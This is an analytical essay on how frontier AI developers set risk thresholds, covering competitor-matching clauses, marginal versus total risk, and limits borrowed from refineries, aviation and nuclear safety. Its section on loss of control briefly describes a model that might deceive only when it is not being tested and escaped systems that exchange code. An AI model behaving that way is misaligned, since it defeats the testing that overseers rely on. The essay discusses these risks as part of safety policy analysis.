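Anthropic also requires itself to publish how its safeguards compare with competitors', and how the comparison affected its decision, if it believes that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. If that small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

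### The argument for matching competitors

The case for these clauses is a version of the counterfactual argument for parity. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, blocking the request on a protected one prevents little harm, but the safeguards still cost money and sometimes block requests from legitimate biologists. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of AI development and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research.

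Williams and Freund came to accept much of Anthropic's reasoning. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred an openly conditional policy to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting duties.

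### Why safeguards could fall together

To use a competitor clause properly, a company must know how capable the other model is, how well protected it is, and how relaxing safeguards would change the total risk. Companies struggle to determine how capable even their own models are. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess because companies keep some of them secret.

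Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some risks. Williams and colleagues say it works for deliberate misuse only if criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. The first two conditions may fail, and Williams and colleagues think the third is unlikely to hold because two models can have complementary strengths.

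The number of accidents depends on how many people use the unsafe model. Suppose weak safeguards lead to one serious injury from bad health advice per million users a year, and strong safeguards cut that to a tenth. A small company has 10 million users and weak safeguards, and a large one has 500 million users and strong safeguards. Together, their models cause 10 + 50 = 60 injuries a year. If the large company relaxes its safeguards to match the small one's, the total rises to 510, and the small company's weak safeguards are a poor reason to allow the additional 450 injuries.

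A competitor clause can also spread one company's low standard to others. OpenAI's requirement that it stay more protective than the competitor would slow this but not prevent it. If protection were scored from 0 to 100, a company at 90 could drop to 21 after a competitor released a model at 20, and others with similar clauses could follow. The railway rule GAMAB at least uses the state of the art as its reference, while a competitor clause can use a model that no regulator has accepted.

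The AI safety researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a justification for building dangerous AI. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, Krueger argues, the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory doesn't excuse it. With only about three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share of the risk might be a tenth to a third of the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction may still be unacceptable. Krueger also points out that a company can satisfy a limit on each increase in risk by taking smaller steps. For example, five releases that each raise the risk by 10% would pass, even though together they raise it by 61%, which would exceed the limit as a single increase.

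Dividing the total evenly can overstate what one company adds, as Krueger accepts. Suppose three companies each have a 50% chance of building a system powerful enough to escape control, that the first such system decides the outcome, and that it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

(1 − 0.5^3) × 0.2 = 17.5%

If any one company withdrew, the risk would be 15%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 2.5 percentage points. But the three contributions add up to 7.5 points, which leaves 10 points of risk that no company counts as its own.

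Courts have faced a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that precautions at that mine alone would not have prevented the cancer, yet some courts would hold all five liable. Marginal risk correctly describes how much one company could reduce the risk by withdrawing, but it can't establish that the total risk is acceptable, so someone has to assess and limit the total as well.

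### Stating the added risk in absolute terms

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also favour measuring marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, but they advise developers to state the increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage of the baseline. They compare heart attacks with shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in some country and sharks kill one, a 5% increase means 5,000 more heart attack deaths a year and one more shark death every 20 years.

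An absolute limit on added risk can help a company choose a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Suppose a company will add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of a biological attack. If one team makes a serious attempt each year, and completing the step being tested leads to an attack one time in 100, the model may raise the team's success rate at that step by at most one percentage point.

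The model in the first table would just meet this limit if the company compared it with its previous model, and would easily meet it if compared with the competitor's model. Compared with people without AI, it would exceed the limit fourfold. A company that states the increase in percentage points therefore still has to specify a baseline. Koessler and colleagues say that developers must define it clearly. They also warn that if each company's estimate accounts for what competitors are expected to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

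Later frameworks follow this advice only in part. Anthropic promises to analyse the "absolute risk" that remains from each threat after its safeguards, which is the total risk, whereas Koessler and colleagues meant the size of the increase. Reporting the total is in some ways better, because it shows how small increases add up. Anthropic (2026) says its reports quantify risk, but the policy sets no maximum probability and relies on phrases such as "significantly more likely". OpenAI's 2025 clause likewise rules out a "meaningful" increase without defining one, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment of several factors.

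This vagueness is understandable, because Koessler and colleagues themselves consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and a company could produce a low estimate to get under a numerical limit. But without a number, a company can decide what counts as "significant" after it has built the model.

### Loss of control has no background rate

When AI makes cyberattacks or biological attacks more likely, there is at least an earlier rate to start from. No AI system has ever taken permanent control away from humanity, and no person or older machine was doing that job badly before. With a background rate of zero, the rule for a relative target becomes

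p(AI) ≤ k × 0 = 0

The margin factor k makes no difference. A tenfold improvement and parity both require a probability of exactly zero, which no developer could demonstrate.

Using a competitor's model as the baseline doesn't help either. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second, independent model with the same chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to about 2%. The second model mostly adds to the risk of losing control, whereas with misuse it might partly replace the first. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

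Developers could instead use their previous model as the baseline and compare how often the old and new models deceive their trainers in tests. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains why a falling rate might mislead them. Some failures stay hidden until they matter, like a flat spare tyre or latent faults in aircraft. A model trained to pass deception tests may learn to deceive only when it isn't being tested, which would lower the measured rate without removing the danger.

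### Borrowing a limit from refineries

With no background rate, one option is to borrow a limit from another industry. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have done this, and that many now limit any one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. Regulators disagree more about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits the paper cites range from a one-in-a-million to a one-in-100-billion chance per year.

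The essay published by MIRI, a research institute that warns against building superintelligence, compares the risk from AI with the risks oil refineries accept. Its author estimates that a well-run American refinery routinely accepts at most about a one-in-10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source, which is close to the yearly death rate on American roads. For human extinction, the author uses an estimate of 5–10% from a 2023 survey of AI experts and concludes that a mature industry would halt work immediately.

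The essay also cites Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project. Some scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. The 5% estimate for AI is nearly 17,000 times that limit. By the author's rough guesses, an international ban on superintelligence and a huge investment in alignment research might together cut the risk a thousandfold, which would still leave it about 17 times Compton's limit.

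The author acknowledges that this comparison is uneven. The 5–10% covers the whole AI field over an unstated period, while the refinery figure covers one hazard for one year. The comparison also leaves out AI's potential benefits. But a 5% chance of everyone dying, spread over a century, is still 0.05% a year, five times the annual chance of a single death considered acceptable at a refinery.

### The "4,000 times" comparison

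The public seems to want AI to meet aviation's safety standard. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. Based on expert forecasters' estimates, Noetel writes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than that of flying, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

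The article doesn't show its calculation, but judging by its figures, it seems to compare expected deaths per year. It puts deaths from commercial flying at about 150 a year. Four thousand times that is 600,000, or about 330 deaths for each of the five daily crashes, which is roughly a planeload.

The forecasts probably come from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. If extinction means eight billion deaths and any lesser catastrophe means 800 million, the expected number is

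0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 800 million ≈ 44 million

Spread over 75 years, that is about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the toll from flying. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and 3%, for a ratio of about 28,000, close to Noetel's figure of 30,000 for AI experts.

If this reconstruction is right, the ratio compares recorded deaths with opinions about an event that has never happened. More than two thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody can check. The ratio also doesn't account for how often people use each technology. If a billion people used AI once a day, 590,000 deaths a year would be about one per 620,000 uses. Noetel's rate for flying is one death per 30 million flights, so the ratio would fall from 4,000 to about 50. But dividing by uses would also be misleading, because a catastrophe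 would kill people who had never used AI as well.

It is also unclear what the 94% meant. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may be thinking of strict inspections or the chance that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, rather than a yearly limit on expected deaths.

### From plane crashes to irreversible harm

Different borrowed rules give very different limits for a catastrophe that kills everyone. The last row of the table extends a Dutch nuclear rule, which Koessler and colleagues describe, far beyond the accidents it was written for. The rule allows an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit 100 times stricter.

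| Borrowed rule | Highest yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| One-in-a-million yearly risk to each person | 10^-6 |
| No more expected deaths than commercial flying | 1.9 × 10^-8 |
| No more expected deaths than one accepted refinery hazard | 1.3 × 10^-14 |
| Dutch nuclear rule for large accidents | 1.6 × 10^-23 |

The first limit in the table is about 60 million billion times looser than the last, so borrowing a rule can't settle what the limit should be, but it does give a rough check. A 5% risk spread over a century is 500 times higher than the loosest limit in the table. Anyone who thinks 5% is a fair estimate and still wants to proceed can't appeal to the standards of other industries and needs an argument about benefits or about what would happen otherwise.

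Aviation's hourly limit would also be too loose for advanced AI. A million copies of an AI system running all year accumulate almost nine billion hours. At 10^-9 catastrophes per hour, that is about nine catastrophes a year, and even one would be too many if it meant human extinction.

An individual-risk limit treats two very different outcomes as equal. A yearly risk of one in a million for everyone alive could mean 8,000 separate deaths each year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that all eight billion people die together. Regulators and engineers can learn from separate deaths, as they did from plane crashes, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake after an extinction. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, which a count of deaths leaves out.

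Yearly limits hide another difference. A society can have one plane crash every ten years indefinitely, but it can suffer an irreversible catastrophe only once. If the chance is one in 1,000 each year, the chance that it happens within a century is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

A limit for irreversible harm should cover the whole period of danger. Compton's limit of three in a million applied to a single decision. If the same limit covered a century, the risk could average only about three in 100 million per year.

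Compton was also weighing a benefit, since leaving the project might have helped Nazi Germany build the bomb first. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because other industries may not offer comparable benefits. Maritime regulators tried a shortcut: they used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because its largest benefits might be scientific discoveries that earn AI developers little.

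The Australian survey also asked about such trade-offs. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. People may choose differently when the trade-off is real, but these answers are better evidence of what risk they would accept from advanced AI than their wish for it to be as safe as flying.
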